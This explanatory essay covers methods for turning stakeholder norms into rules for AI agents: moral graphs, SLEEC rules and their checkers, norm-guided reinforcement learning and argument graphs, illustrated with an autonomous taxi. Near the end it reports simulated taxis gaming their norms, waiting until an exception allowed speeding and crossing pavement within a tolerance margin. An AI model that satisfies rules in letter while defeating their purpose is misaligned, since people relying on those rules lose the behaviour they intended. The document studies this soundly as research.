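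A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about how ChatGPT should respond to one of three requests, which the participant could choose. In the first, a Christian girl who was considering an abortion asked what to do. In the second, a parent wanted advice about a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework. The third was for a description of the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. When participants answered with a rule or slogan, the chatbot asked what good the rule protected, when they had faced a similar choice, or whom they admired for making such choices well. It then wrote a card, which the participant could correct. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

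Similarly, a cyclist who begins with "Ban taxis from stopping" might end up with a card about whether anyone has to brake suddenly and whether the passenger can see approaching bicycles before opening the door. The company can respond to those concerns by changing where its taxis stop. But neither the card nor a ranking of values determines whether a particular stop is allowed.

### Judging which value is wiser

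The cards alone do not show which value should guide the model when several apply. The researchers therefore use a moral graph, in which each arrow points from one value to another that participants consider wiser in a given context. Participants consider value A wiser than value B if they think someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B in that context. A might clarify what was important about B, or balance B with other concerns, but deciding that something else matters more is not enough.

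To collect these judgements, GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. If a majority says yes, the graph gains an arrow. For the parenting question, participants agreed that someone who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, because curiosity could achieve more of discipline's purpose. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, which they saw as important in a different way.

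The researchers rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. A value scores highly if other high-scoring values have arrows pointing to it.

Here is a small invented graph for a taxi collecting a passenger on a busy road. "Short waits" pays attention to how long the passenger has been standing there. "Road courtesy" looks at who has to brake or swerve. "Safe boarding" considers whether the passenger can reach the taxi without danger to anyone. Twenty people judge each move:

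| Move | Yes | No | Not sure | Arrow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Short waits → Road courtesy | 16 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Road courtesy → Safe boarding | 11 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Short waits → Safe boarding | 8 | 9 | 3 | No |

A simple version of PageRank calculates each score as follows:

score(v) = 0.15 + 0.85 × sum of score(u) / L(u)

The sum covers every value u with an arrow to v, and L(u) is the number of arrows leaving u. No arrows lead to Short waits, so it scores 0.15. Road courtesy scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.28. Safe boarding has the highest score, at 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28, or 0.39.

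A simple approval count would give a different winner. Road courtesy received 80% yes votes, while Safe boarding received 48% (19 of 40). Klingefjord and colleagues see this difference as an advantage. They compare the method to asking everyone to recommend the best person they know for a job and then following the chain of recommendations, which may lead to somebody few people could have named.

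The chain may also contradict people's direct judgements. Safe boarding ranks above Short waits, although more people rejected that direct move than accepted it. The researchers assume that judgements of wisdom carry over from one arrow to the next, and say that this seems to hold for at least one step but needs more study. In a small graph, a single answer can also change the result. If one of the eleven people who approved the second move had answered "not sure", the arrow would disappear, Safe boarding would fall from first place to joint last, and Road courtesy would win.

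### What the participants thought

The study's 500 participants represented the US population by age, sex and political affiliation, and half of them finished within 15 minutes. After the researchers merged duplicates, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. They found only one small cycle, in which each value was supposedly wiser than the one before it, and they left its arrows out of the ranking.

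When asked about the process, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also ran two comparison studies, with 300 people in each, on Polis, the voting platform used for the public constitution. The interviews and stories scored higher than Polis on every question relevant to legitimacy. But people may prefer a conversation about their own lives to voting on strangers' statements, so these answers are better evidence about the experience than about the quality of the graph.

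The researchers showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value's position was fair. An appendix to the paper describes this result as 89% endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim, because a person can accept the position as fair without thinking the other value is wiser.

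To test whether the process could recognise expertise, the researchers looked at 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more judgements to the graph, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This is encouraging for groups whose relevant experience is rare, such as passengers who cannot walk from a car park. But the result concerns one value on one question, and that value appeared in only 22% of the 60 conversations, which produced 20 different values.

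Participants also chose which values would be wise to apply to their question. They picked values from other questions about as often as values from their own (38.3% and 38.2%). The researchers take this as a sign that values carry over to new situations. But their software chose which values to offer by similarity to the participant's own value, which may have made the two sources harder to tell apart.

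### Has anyone trained a model on a moral graph?

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest two ways of turning the graph into a training signal. In the first, software identifies the context of a conversation and retrieves the highest-ranked value for it, and people or a language model rate how well each possible answer follows that value. In the second, a model writes one answer for each relevant value, and a reward model learns to prefer answers based on wiser values. They tested neither method, but the paper includes a sample conversation in which GPT-4, without extra training, looked up cards from the graph and used them to advise one of the researchers, who played a parent whose child did not want to take his medication.

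The Meaning Alignment Institute, where the three researchers worked, later trained a model. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* describes a small grant to generate artificial training data from theories of moral learning and fine-tune an open model on it. The institute's *Research Applications* lists a large artificial moral graph for this purpose as work in progress. The resulting model appears to be WiseLLama-8B, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model. According to the institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, the model learned from artificial conversations about values, first by imitating examples and then from pairs of better and worse answers.

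Developers have therefore trained a model on explicitly stated values, but it is unclear from the published description whether the 500 Americans' graph was part of the training data. This matters because the participants approved their own graph. If a taxi were trained on values that a language model had invented, its developers could not claim that the interviewed cyclists and passengers had approved those values.

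### Whose idea of wisdom?

GPT-4 writes each story to make the change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants then say whether it is one. The story may persuade people who would otherwise disagree. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and hope to replace the invented stories with real ones from participants' conversations. A developer could also test for this persuasion by showing half the participants a story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction. If majorities approve both directions, the arrows reflect how persuasive GPT-4 is.

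The interview can alter a person's view even before that. The paper reproduces a conversation with a Christian participant who considered abortion murder. The chatbot wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted this for Christian users, but objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow another religion. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. She still accepted it only for fellow Christians, and the chatbot then submitted the value. The card shown in the paper omits this restriction. The chatbot's reassurance is also hard to reconcile with the project's aim of building a common graph to guide a model.

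In the graph, her value led to a more highly ranked one called "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises a person's own relationship with faith and their conscience. The researchers present this value as less ideological and report that participants widely endorsed it as wiser. Believers who think scripture outranks conscience might call it a different value rather than a wiser version of hers. She had begun with a prohibition, which the format cannot represent because it records only what people pay attention to.

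The researchers reply that they define wisdom from the point of view of the person who holds the value. They specify no ultimate good and require only that people recognise a change as an improvement. They also found no correlation between how ideological people's first answers were and how well they felt their values had been represented, so it is unlikely that most people with strong views felt misrepresented, although the average can hide individual cases such as this one.

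*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), whose authors include all three researchers, develops this defence. It argues for jointly aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value, and for recording values in "thick" models that include how those values are structured and justified. The paper compares such a model to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences without dictating what they say. It also argues that no method is neutral. For example, a researcher who asks people to compare options must first choose the options, and that choice depends on a view of what matters.

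This is a good reply to anyone who thinks ratings or votes avoid the problem, but a grammar can still make some things impossible to express. A person can state "whether the passenger is safe" on a value card, but not "never stop in a cycle lane", and that prohibition may be exactly what some cyclists want to express. *Full-Stack Alignment* discusses other models for norms besides value cards, including ones that test whether people could justify a rule to each other. It describes thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It also leaves open whether values recorded on value cards can reliably guide an agent in ways that users would endorse.

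Judged cases could help answer that question for the taxi. Residents could first agree on the "Safe boarding" card, then judge 50 stops without looking at it, while a model judges the same stops using only the card. If the model allows a stop in a cycle lane that nearly everyone rejects, the residents can decide whether to amend the card or add the prohibition as a separate rule.

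## Can formal rules be read by stakeholders and checked by machines?

If residents want to add a ban on stopping in cycle lanes, someone has to write the rule so that software applies it the same way every time. Logicians have developed a notation for this, and engineers have built a more readable rule language.

### Obligations, permissions and prohibitions

Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, has three basic operators. O p means that p is obligatory, P p that it is permissible, and F p that it is forbidden. Forbidding something is the same as requiring its absence, so F p equals O ¬p, where ¬ means "not".

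Most norms also depend on the situation. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, asked 80 people what one should do, or may not do, in pictured scenes such as a library or a beach. For each of eight scenes, they took the ten most common answers of each kind. Of the resulting 80 things people should do, 70 came up for only one scene, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

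The notation therefore puts a condition after a vertical line. Alcaraz writes the taxi norm as follows:

F(stop | on_road)

The norm "when the taxi is on the road, it must not stop" differs from an "if" statement in elementary logic, which is true whenever its condition is false. Under that logical reading, both "if it is on the road, it must stop" and "if it is on the road, it must not stop" would be true of a taxi in a garage. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* suggests avoiding such problems by treating a norm as a direct relation between an action and a context.

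The company's exception, with the conditions that limit it, becomes a permission:

P(stop | on_road ∧ taxi ∧ in_service ∧ not parking_near ∧ not high_speed_road)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The word "not" differs from ¬ here because it covers anything the agent cannot establish. If the taxi loses its map of car parks, "not parking_near" holds and the taxi may stop. With ¬parking_near, the taxi would need evidence that there was no car park nearby, so without the map it would have to drive on. The company would probably prefer the first version and the police the second, but both could agree to the English sentence "unless there is parking nearby".

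### Exceptions and overriding norms

The ban and the permission conflict, and there are two ways to understand what happens when the permission wins. The permission may be an exception, so the ban doesn't bind the taxi, which can stop without violating anything. Or the ban may still bind the taxi while something stronger overrides it, in which case the taxi is right to stop but still commits a violation. The second reading suits a taxi that brakes for a pedestrian, since it would have been better not to have to stop there at all.

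Alcaraz uses the first reading for the taxi's pick-ups. The choice matters in training because an agent that counts violations will learn to avoid them. If the ban has an exception, the taxi can stop for a passenger without a violation whenever the conditions hold. If the ban is only overridden, every pick-up on the road counts as a violation, so the taxi has a reason to use a car park 100 metres away even though the police would accept a stop there on the road. The company and the police could therefore agree on when the taxi may stop but still want different behaviour from it.

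### Rules in "when, then, unless" form

Few stakeholders can read logical notation. SLEEC rules express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms in language closer to English, so that lawyers, ethicists and engineers can write them together. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), the rules govern how a system responds to particular circumstances, not its overall goals, so the company would still decide what its taxis are for.

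The taxi norm might look like this:

```
when PassengerWaiting and onRoad then not StopOnRoad
     unless inService
     unless parkingNear then not StopOnRoad
     unless highSpeedRoad then not StopOnRoad
```

Names with a capital letter are events, and the others are "measures", facts the agent can look up when it needs them. If several "unless" clauses apply, the last one takes precedence. A clause without a "then" cancels the rule. A taxi on duty may therefore stop, but the ban applies again if there is a car park nearby.

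A police officer could probably follow this after a short explanation, but the order of the clauses is easy to overlook. Moving "unless inService" to the end would allow every taxi on duty to stop, even on a motorway. Clause order is not a problem for machines, because *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives the rules a precise logical meaning that a robot can apply with standard reasoning software.

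### From a principle to a rule

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* works through the example of ALMI, a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook, and calls for help in an emergency. The project chose these tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The rules emerge in four steps:

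1. **Capabilities.** The developers list what the robot can perceive and do. A camera can detect a fall, but it also raises questions about privacy. A robot that can recognise an emergency also needs a way to call someone.
2. **Principles.** A group that includes ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users chooses the relevant principles, such as respect for autonomy.
3. **Proxies.** For each principle, the group finds something the robot can check. Assent stands in for autonomy, and the robot uses voice recognition to detect it.
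4. **Rules.** The group asks what each capability is for in light of these proxies, and writes rules for using it.

Two of the resulting rules concern emergencies:

- **R2:** If the smoke alarm goes off, the robot must call for help within two minutes.
- **R3:** If it finds someone on the floor, it has four minutes to call for help. But if the measure "humanAssents" is false, it may not call during those four minutes.

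### What the checks find

The two rules can conflict, though each looks sensible on its own. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off 30 seconds later. R2 requires a call within two minutes of the alarm, but R3 prohibits one until four minutes after the fall. One program finds such conflicts by translating the rules into a formal language and searching for a sequence of events in which the robot cannot obey both. The researchers resolved this conflict by shortening R3's ban to one minute.

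A second program, LEGOS-SLEEC, examines all the rules together. It showed that under R3 the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, because someone who cannot answer cannot assent. The researchers limited the ban to responsive users. The robot then needed a way to tell whether a user was responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person replied.

The programs can prove that rules conflict, but choosing a repair is a moral decision. After the first repair, a conscious person who refuses help can prevent a call for only one minute, even when there is no fire. The researchers could instead have kept the four minutes and lifted the ban only if the smoke alarm went off. That would also remove the conflict, and the person on the floor might well prefer it.

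Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe five faults that the program can detect. The taxi examples here are invented.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | Whenever the rule applies, the agent must break some rule | One rule requires a stop for every passenger, and another bans all stops |
| Conflict in some situations | The rules clash only in certain circumstances | The taxi must collect the passenger within two minutes and use a car park, but the car park is three minutes away |
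| Redundancy | Removing the rule would not allow anything new | A ban on stopping in cycle lanes duplicates a ban on stopping in any lane |
| Excessive restriction | The rules prevent something the agent should be able to do | A passenger who cannot walk to the car park can never board |
| Gap | The agent can obey every rule and still do something unacceptable | The taxi stops legally, then opens its door in front of a cyclist |

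The last two checks work only if someone first specifies what the agent must be able to do and what it must never do. If nobody mentions the cyclist, the program will not find the gap.

### Can stakeholders use the checks?

Kolyakov and colleagues tried an early version with eight people: two engineers, a safety analyst, a doctor, a psychologist, a lawyer, a philosopher and an ethicist. The participants read descriptions of what various systems could do, wrote rules for them, and checked the rules with the researchers. The program found 40 faults in the 233 rules they wrote, about one for every six. These were well-educated people trying to write good rules, so a group writing rules for taxis should expect faults too.

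Participants found writing the rules difficult and slow. The program did not point out typing errors or undefined events, so they often had to guess what was wrong. When it found a conflict, it listed the value of every measure at every moment, and the systems in the researchers' case studies had an average of 25 measures each.

The researchers then built a version that showed only the relevant measures. For a conflict in the ALMI rules, this reduced the list from 15 values to three. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor tried both versions, and all four worked faster with the new one. The average time to understand and repair a fault fell by 43% for conflicts and 52% for gaps. The clearer explanations may account for only some of this improvement, because each person used the two versions on different systems and the new version also completed parts of the rules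 automatically. For gaps, the new version also suggests which existing rules might need changing, but the suggestions helped less when there were more than four.

People without technical training also find it hard to interpret the output of the program that searches for conflicting sequences of events. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to explain the output to them. This could make it much easier for the company and the police to discuss a conflict. But a language model can misdescribe a correct proof, so an engineer should compare its explanation with the original sequence.

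The same tool paper describes the rule language as accessible to lawyers, ethicists and regulators. The tests of LEGOS-SLEEC support this claim for reading and repairing rules, but less clearly for writing them. All the participants were professionals, and a care home resident might find even reading the rules much harder.

### Learning to expect violations

The developers of SLEEC suggest using the rules to label training examples as compliant or non-compliant, and to restrict the agent's actions after training. They illustrate this with ALMI but do not report how well an agent learned.

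The norm-guided agent developed by the researcher Neufeld, which Alcaraz builds on, gives a more exact account of how rules can become a training signal:

1. Each state carries labels, such as "on_road" and "stop".
2. Constitutive norms add further facts. In one example, a red fence counts as not white.
3. The program compares these facts with the regulative norms. If fences must be white, a state with a red fence contains a violation.
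4. After each action, the agent receives the usual reward and, separately, −1 for every violation.
5. The agent learns an estimate for each: Q_R for future reward and Q_V for future violations.

The second estimate uses the same Q-learning rule as the first, with violations in place of reward. If an action leads to one immediate violation on every fifth attempt and none later, its Q_V should approach −0.2.

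The estimates are separate, so a developer can see whether the taxi avoids an action for being slow or for breaking a rule. But the total does not show which rule, and a simple count gives a brief illegal stop the same weight as driving at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

### Choosing with a threshold

The agent still has to combine the two estimates when it acts. Neufeld's method is thresholded selection, which lets the designer decide how many expected violations are acceptable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a taxi can collect a passenger in three ways:

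| Action | Expected violations (Q_V) | Expected reward (Q_R) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stop on the road | −1.00 | 100 |
| Try a lay-by that is sometimes full | −0.08 | 80 |
| Drive to a car park | 0.00 | 60 |

With a threshold of −0.1, the agent chooses as follows:

1. It starts with all three actions.
2. It keeps those with a Q_V of at least −0.1, which leaves the lay-by and the car park.
3. It picks the one with the higher reward, the lay-by.

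If no action meets the threshold, the agent keeps the one with the fewest expected violations and uses reward only to break a tie. A taxi whose only options are to stop on the road or block a junction therefore chooses the lesser violation. A strict ordering would have sent the taxi in the example to the car park, because even a small risk of a violation would have ruled out the lay-by.

Alcaraz considers the choice of threshold somewhat arbitrary. The threshold is also a norm, since someone has decided that eight illegal stops in every 100 attempts are acceptable. The written rules would not reveal this number, but stakeholders could discuss it if the developer told them about it.

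The discount factor γ can make the threshold more lenient than it looks. If γ is 0.9, a violation certain to happen 22 steps later contributes only 0.9²², or about 0.098, to the estimate, so an action leading to it would pass a threshold of −0.1. For tasks with a definite end, Alcaraz recommends setting γ to 1 when estimating violations, so that later ones count in full.

### Blocking forbidden actions

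A simpler option is to prevent the agent from breaking rules. Neufeld and colleagues also designed a supervisor that removes the actions forbidden in the current situation and lets the agent choose among the rest. The SLEEC guardrails similarly prevent a robot from calling for help when a user who has fallen refuses it.

The weakness of this approach is that it allows legal actions that make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a taxi with a nearly empty battery may approach a long bridge where stopping is forbidden. Driving onto the bridge breaks no rule, so the supervisor allows it. Halfway across, the battery runs out and the taxi has to stop. An agent that had learned expected violations in training would recharge first, because driving onto the bridge in that state usually leads to one.

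The supervisor also cannot help the agent when every action is forbidden. Alcaraz points out that the agent must then choose an illegal action without having learned which would have the least serious consequences.

Blocking doesn't require an agent to commit violations first. Neufeld's learning agent has to commit them before it can predict them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street. Developers can also update guardrails without retraining the whole agent, for example when the rules on consent change. A taxi could reasonably use both methods, learning in simulation to avoid the bridge and relying on a guardrail for a few rules it must never break.

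Engineers can also check a design against the rules before building it. In the ALMI example, they had accidentally given the robot's current task priority over emergencies. A verification program produced a sequence in which a person fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the call for help came after five minutes instead of four. The program analyses a diagram of the robot's behaviour, so engineers would first have to produce one for a taxi that had learned by trial and error.

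### Connecting words to sensors

A program can check that rules about "parkingNear" are consistent without a definition of the term, but the taxi must detect whether a car park is nearby. Alcaraz describes three ways to turn the taxi's data into facts. Developers can write a simple test, such as comparing a speed with a limit. They can write a function that generates facts, for example by counting nearby cars. Or they can use another AI system to interpret images, sounds or text, which takes more resources and is harder to set up.

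Even the simple tests can go wrong. One of Alcaraz's examples adds the fact "speeding" when the taxi's speed is at or above the limit. A taxi driving at exactly 50 km/h in a 50 km/h zone would therefore count as speeding, although elsewhere he treats that speed as the best legal choice. The norm F(speeding) is the same in both places, so stakeholders who had read and approved it would have no reason to suspect a problem unless they also saw the test.

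More abstract terms are harder for machines to check. In 2019, *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* held that artificial agents could not recognise the relations between people, roles and places that define a social context. Current models are much better at this, but someone still has to decide what the models should look for. For example, the measure "humanAssents" may depend on whether a confused person who mumbles "fine" is agreeing to a call or asking to be left alone.

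Differing timescales are another difficulty. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* notes that a person's consent may last for days or weeks, while an agent processes sensor data many times a second. Developers have to decide how often the agent should ask for consent again.

### Who writes the rules?

Neufeld's agent needs experts to supply all the norms and thresholds in advance. The SLEEC process involves more people, but its developers report that stakeholders without technical training often propose rules that engineers cannot implement, while engineers overlook nuances in what stakeholders want. If the group cannot agree, it can cancel the project. The developers consider this a good outcome because it prevents the release of an agent that might violate people's norms.

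Alternatively, a computer could write the rules. Residents would label recorded journeys as acceptable or unacceptable, and a program would search for a conditional norm that classified them all correctly. This problem is NP-complete, meaning a proposed answer is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

The search can become very large even for a simple norm. Suppose a norm has three parts: when a ban begins, what it forbids and when it ends. If there are ten yes-or-no facts, each part can require each fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it. That gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions of each part and about 206 trillion possible norms. Adding one more fact multiplies the total by 27.

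The task can still be feasible in practice, because good search methods avoid testing most combinations and many real problems are much easier than the worst case. Developers can also limit the facts a norm may mention, or accept a norm that misclassifies a few journeys, but each shortcut affects the result. If they leave cycle lanes out of the list of facts to save time, the program will search for another way to separate good stops from bad ones, and may produce a rule about the width of the road. Residents would have to read the rule to notice this, so the program is more useful for proposing rules than for making the final choice.

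### What happens to the reasons?

The "unless" clauses in a SLEEC rule at least show that somebody wanted an exception. Even this can disappear when a machine processes the rule. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that people can write the same rule in several equivalent ways, which complicates analysis. A translation into a standard form solves this by turning the "unless" clauses into ordinary conditions. The taxi norm would become something like this:

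```
when PassengerWaiting and onRoad
     and (not inService or parkingNear or highSpeedRoad)
then not StopOnRoad
```

The taxi would behave exactly as before, but a reader could no longer tell that one party had asked for an exception and the other had limited it. The original version shows this structure, although it does not name the parties or give their reasons. The fuller format that Malle and colleagues propose records the community, the context, the action, how strongly people demand it and how many comply, but it also has no place for reasons.

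Developers can record the reasons for each rule separately and link them to the rule. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) does this for a system that monitors patients' vital signs. In its example, a new consent setting takes effect while the system is tracking a patient outdoors. One rule requires the tracking to stop and another requires it to continue, so the system gets stuck. LEGOS-SLEEC identifies the two rules, and the developers can trace them back to the values and compromises that stakeholders discussed. They can then ask the patient whether a change of consent should apply immediately or at the end of the walk.

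Without such links, later readers have only the rule. ALMI's revised R3 bans a call for one minute if a responsive user refuses help. The researchers chose one minute because of a conflict with the smoke alarm, but a nurse reading the rule might assume that doctors had decided how long it was safe to wait.

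## Can arguments for and against a norm be used to train an agent?

An argument graph preserves more of a dispute than a finished rule because it records each consideration separately, along with which others it defeats. Alcaraz trained a simulated taxi with such graphs, building on a method logicians developed for working out who wins a debate.

### Which arguments survive?

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced these graphs in 1995. His method ignores the content of the arguments and works out which of them can stand together. It uses four definitions:

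- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member.
- A set defends an argument if some member attacks each of that argument's attackers.
- A set is complete if it is conflict-free and contains exactly the arguments it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete set.

To find the grounded extension by hand, you accept every argument that nothing attacks and reject every argument that an accepted one attacks. You then ignore the rejected arguments and repeat until nothing changes.

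Suppose a taxi on duty has stopped on an ordinary road beside a car park closed for repairs. "Is a taxi" attacks the ban on stopping, "parking near" attacks "is a taxi", and an invented fourth argument, "car park closed", attacks "parking near".

| Round | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car park closed, because nothing attacks it | Parking near |
| 2 | Is a taxi, because its only attacker is out | Ban on stopping |

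The grounded extension contains "car park closed" and "is a taxi", so the taxi may stop. If the car park reopens, "parking near" is no longer attacked, so it defeats "is a taxi" and the ban applies again.

Stakeholders can therefore add an exception to an exception by drawing another arrow, and the chain can be as long as they like. They also don't have to put the clauses in a particular order, as they would in a SLEEC rule. But if two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, the procedure accepts neither.

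### A smart home with three advisers

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, use argument graphs to advise an agent on what to do. In their example, a house with cameras detects a teenager smoking marijuana where the drug is illegal. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. Stakeholder models represent the family, the manufacturer and the law, and the debate has five arguments:

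- **A (parents):** Smoking is bad behaviour, so the house should tell the parents, and then it should not tell the police.
- **B (law):** Smoking is illegal, so the house should tell the police.
- **C (manufacturer):** The house should do good to its customers, so it should not report them unless the law requires it.
- **D (child):** If the smoking is for a medical purpose, it does not count as illegal.
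- **E (observation):** The smoking is recreational.

E defeats D, but B conflicts with both A and C. Two sets of arguments can each defend themselves, {B, E} and {A, C, E}. The debate has settled why the teenager was smoking, but whether to call the police remains open.

To choose between the two sets, the researchers rank the values behind the arguments: legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to customers, and health. Under one rule, a set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. The house then calls the police, because only {B, E} promotes legality. Under a second rule, the two sets tie. If autonomy ranked first, the house would not call the police under the first rule. The researchers take the ranking as given, so the outcome depends on a ranking that none of the three parties has argued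 about.

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, developed the system further. It now has three stages:

1. The program compares the stakeholders' arguments, and the attacks between them may already settle the matter.
2. If not, it combines the stakeholders' norms, so that one argument can draw on what several of them know.
3. If that fails too, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the situation.

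*The Jiminy Advisor* describes these methods as adding arguments, adding attacks and revising attacks in the graph. The second stage is the most interesting for deliberation. For example, the taxi company may know that a passenger uses a wheelchair, and the police may accept kerbside stops for wheelchair users. Combining their models justifies a stop that neither model could justify alone.

Jiminy advises the agent before it acts and cannot learn from the results. Alcaraz therefore thinks that Jiminy, like Neufeld's supervisor, can allow a step that makes a later violation unavoidable. Jiminy also needs a lot of computation while the agent is running.

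### Turning a debate into a reward

AJAR, an earlier system by Alcaraz and others, uses argument graphs during training instead. Each of its judges is a program with a graph for one moral value, such as environmental sustainability. Some arguments support the agent's behaviour, some oppose it, and neutral ones only defeat other arguments. For example, "high gas emissions" counts against sustainability, but "not often activated" can defeat it.

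After each action, a judge keeps the arguments that fit the situation and computes the grounded extension. One possible score is the share of accepted arguments that favour the agent:

score = arguments for / (arguments for + arguments against)

If there are no accepted arguments for or against the norm, the score is 0.5. With two accepted arguments for and one against, it is 0.67. If a neutral argument defeats the one against, the score rises to 1.

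AJAR then combines the judges' scores with the reward for the agent's task. An agent can therefore make up for a poor score by performing its task well. Alcaraz accepts this for ethical values, which people often balance against other goals, but not for norms that they treat as obligations. He also considers AJAR's way of combining the scores largely arbitrary. Since each value has only one judge, stakeholders who view that value differently never answer each other.

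### The taxi, step by step

Alcaraz's newer system, π-NoCCHIO, keeps AJAR's idea of judging during training, takes its stakeholder models from Jiminy, and uses a learner based on Neufeld's agent. The stakeholder models now supply arguments about whether a norm applies to the situation the agent has reached, rather than about what the agent should do. These arguments are simpler because nobody has to estimate in advance how likely an action is to cause harm.

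In the main example, it is 16:23 and a taxi on duty has stopped on a city road next to an almost empty car park. The program judges the stop as follows:

1. It turns the taxi's data into facts, such as "stopped", "on the road", "in a city" and "car park within 40 metres".
2. Each stakeholder model turns the facts into arguments. The company's model produces "is a taxi" and "no traffic", and the police's model produces "parking near" and "no exceptions in cities". "Not in service" does not come up, because the taxi works until 19:00.
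3. The program pools the arguments and attacks, and builds one graph for each norm.
4. It computes the grounded extension of each graph.
5. It gives a score of −1 if the norm stands and the taxi has not complied with it, and 0 otherwise.

| Norm | Argument for an exception | Argument against the exception | Does the norm stand? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| No speeding | No traffic | No exceptions in cities | Yes | 0 |
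| No stopping on the road | Is a taxi | Parking near | Yes | −1 |

The taxi is standing still, so it complies with the speed limit but breaks the ban on stopping. Its total score for violations is −1, which is separate from its usual reward. If the car park had been full, "parking near" would not have been raised and the same stop would have scored 0.

The company might reply that its exception also defeats the parking condition. The two arguments would then attack each other, and neither would be in the grounded extension. In that case, π-NoCCHIO uses a ranking of the stakeholders. If the ranking does not settle the dispute, the program treats the ban as rejected, and the taxi may stop without a violation. The police would probably prefer the opposite default, so the parties should discuss it before training.

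### Penalty or priority?

Like Neufeld's agent, the taxi keeps separate estimates of reward and violations. The table gives both estimates for when a customer is waiting at the roadside near a parking spot. The last column shows what would happen if the designer instead subtracted a fixed penalty of 30 for each violation.

| Action | Expected reward | Violations signal | Reward after a penalty of 30 |
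|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 | 70 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 | 50 |

Alcaraz's main method, strict lexicographic selection, compares actions by violations first and then by reward, so the taxi drives on at 50 km/h. With the penalty, the taxi would stop on the road, because stopping would score 70 and driving on would score 60.

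A penalty of 50 would correct this, since stopping would then be worth only 50. But if the company doubled the points deducted for making a customer wait, driving on at 50 km/h would lose 80 points instead of 40 and be worth 20, so stopping would score higher again. The designer would have to check the penalty every time the company changed the rewards. With strict selection, the company can change the rewards without making a violation worthwhile.

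If rewards have an upper limit, a large enough penalty can produce the same choices as strict selection. Alcaraz also rejects multiplying the reward by zero after a violation, because an agent with a negative reward would gain from breaking a norm, and a second violation would add no penalty.

Strict selection has a drawback too, because a tiny difference in expected violations can decide the choice even when it is only an error from imperfect training. Alcaraz therefore offers a tolerant version, which keeps every action whose expected violations are within a margin δ of the lowest, then picks the one with the highest reward. In his example, three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. Strict selection picks the first. With a margin of 0.3, the tolerant version keeps the first two and picks the second for its higher reward.

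The margin is measured from the best available action, whereas Neufeld's agent uses a fixed threshold. If the best action has one expected violation, a margin of 0.3 also allows actions with up to 1.3. Neufeld's method would fall back on the action with the fewest. The tolerant version is therefore more lenient when even the best action is expected to violate a norm.

### What did the experiments test?

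Alcaraz tested the system on the ten-by-ten grid described earlier. At each step, the taxi chose one of four directions and drove slowly or fast. One passenger waited on the road and another waited where the taxi could park, but the taxi lost 5 points for the extra walk if it collected the second. It gained 100 points for delivering a passenger and lost 1 point per step, or 0.5 at the higher speed. The three norms banned driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road.

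In the first variant, the trained taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without violations. It lost the two points because it could not predict exactly when morning would end. Taxis were off duty in the morning, so the exception for stopping on the road did not yet apply, and the taxi took a step back instead of collecting its passenger.

In the second variant, the taxi was not penalised for waiting before the pick-up, and it also earned points for collecting a passenger. It reached the optimum of 140.5, again without violations, by waiting until evening, when an exception allowed it to drive fast. This complied with the norms, but it was not the purpose of the exception.

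In another grid, a small piece of pavement offered a shortcut. The strict taxi drove around it, while the tolerant taxi, with a margin of one violation, drove across it and earned more. No stakeholder had argued for an exception to the ban on driving on the pavement, but the margin created one.

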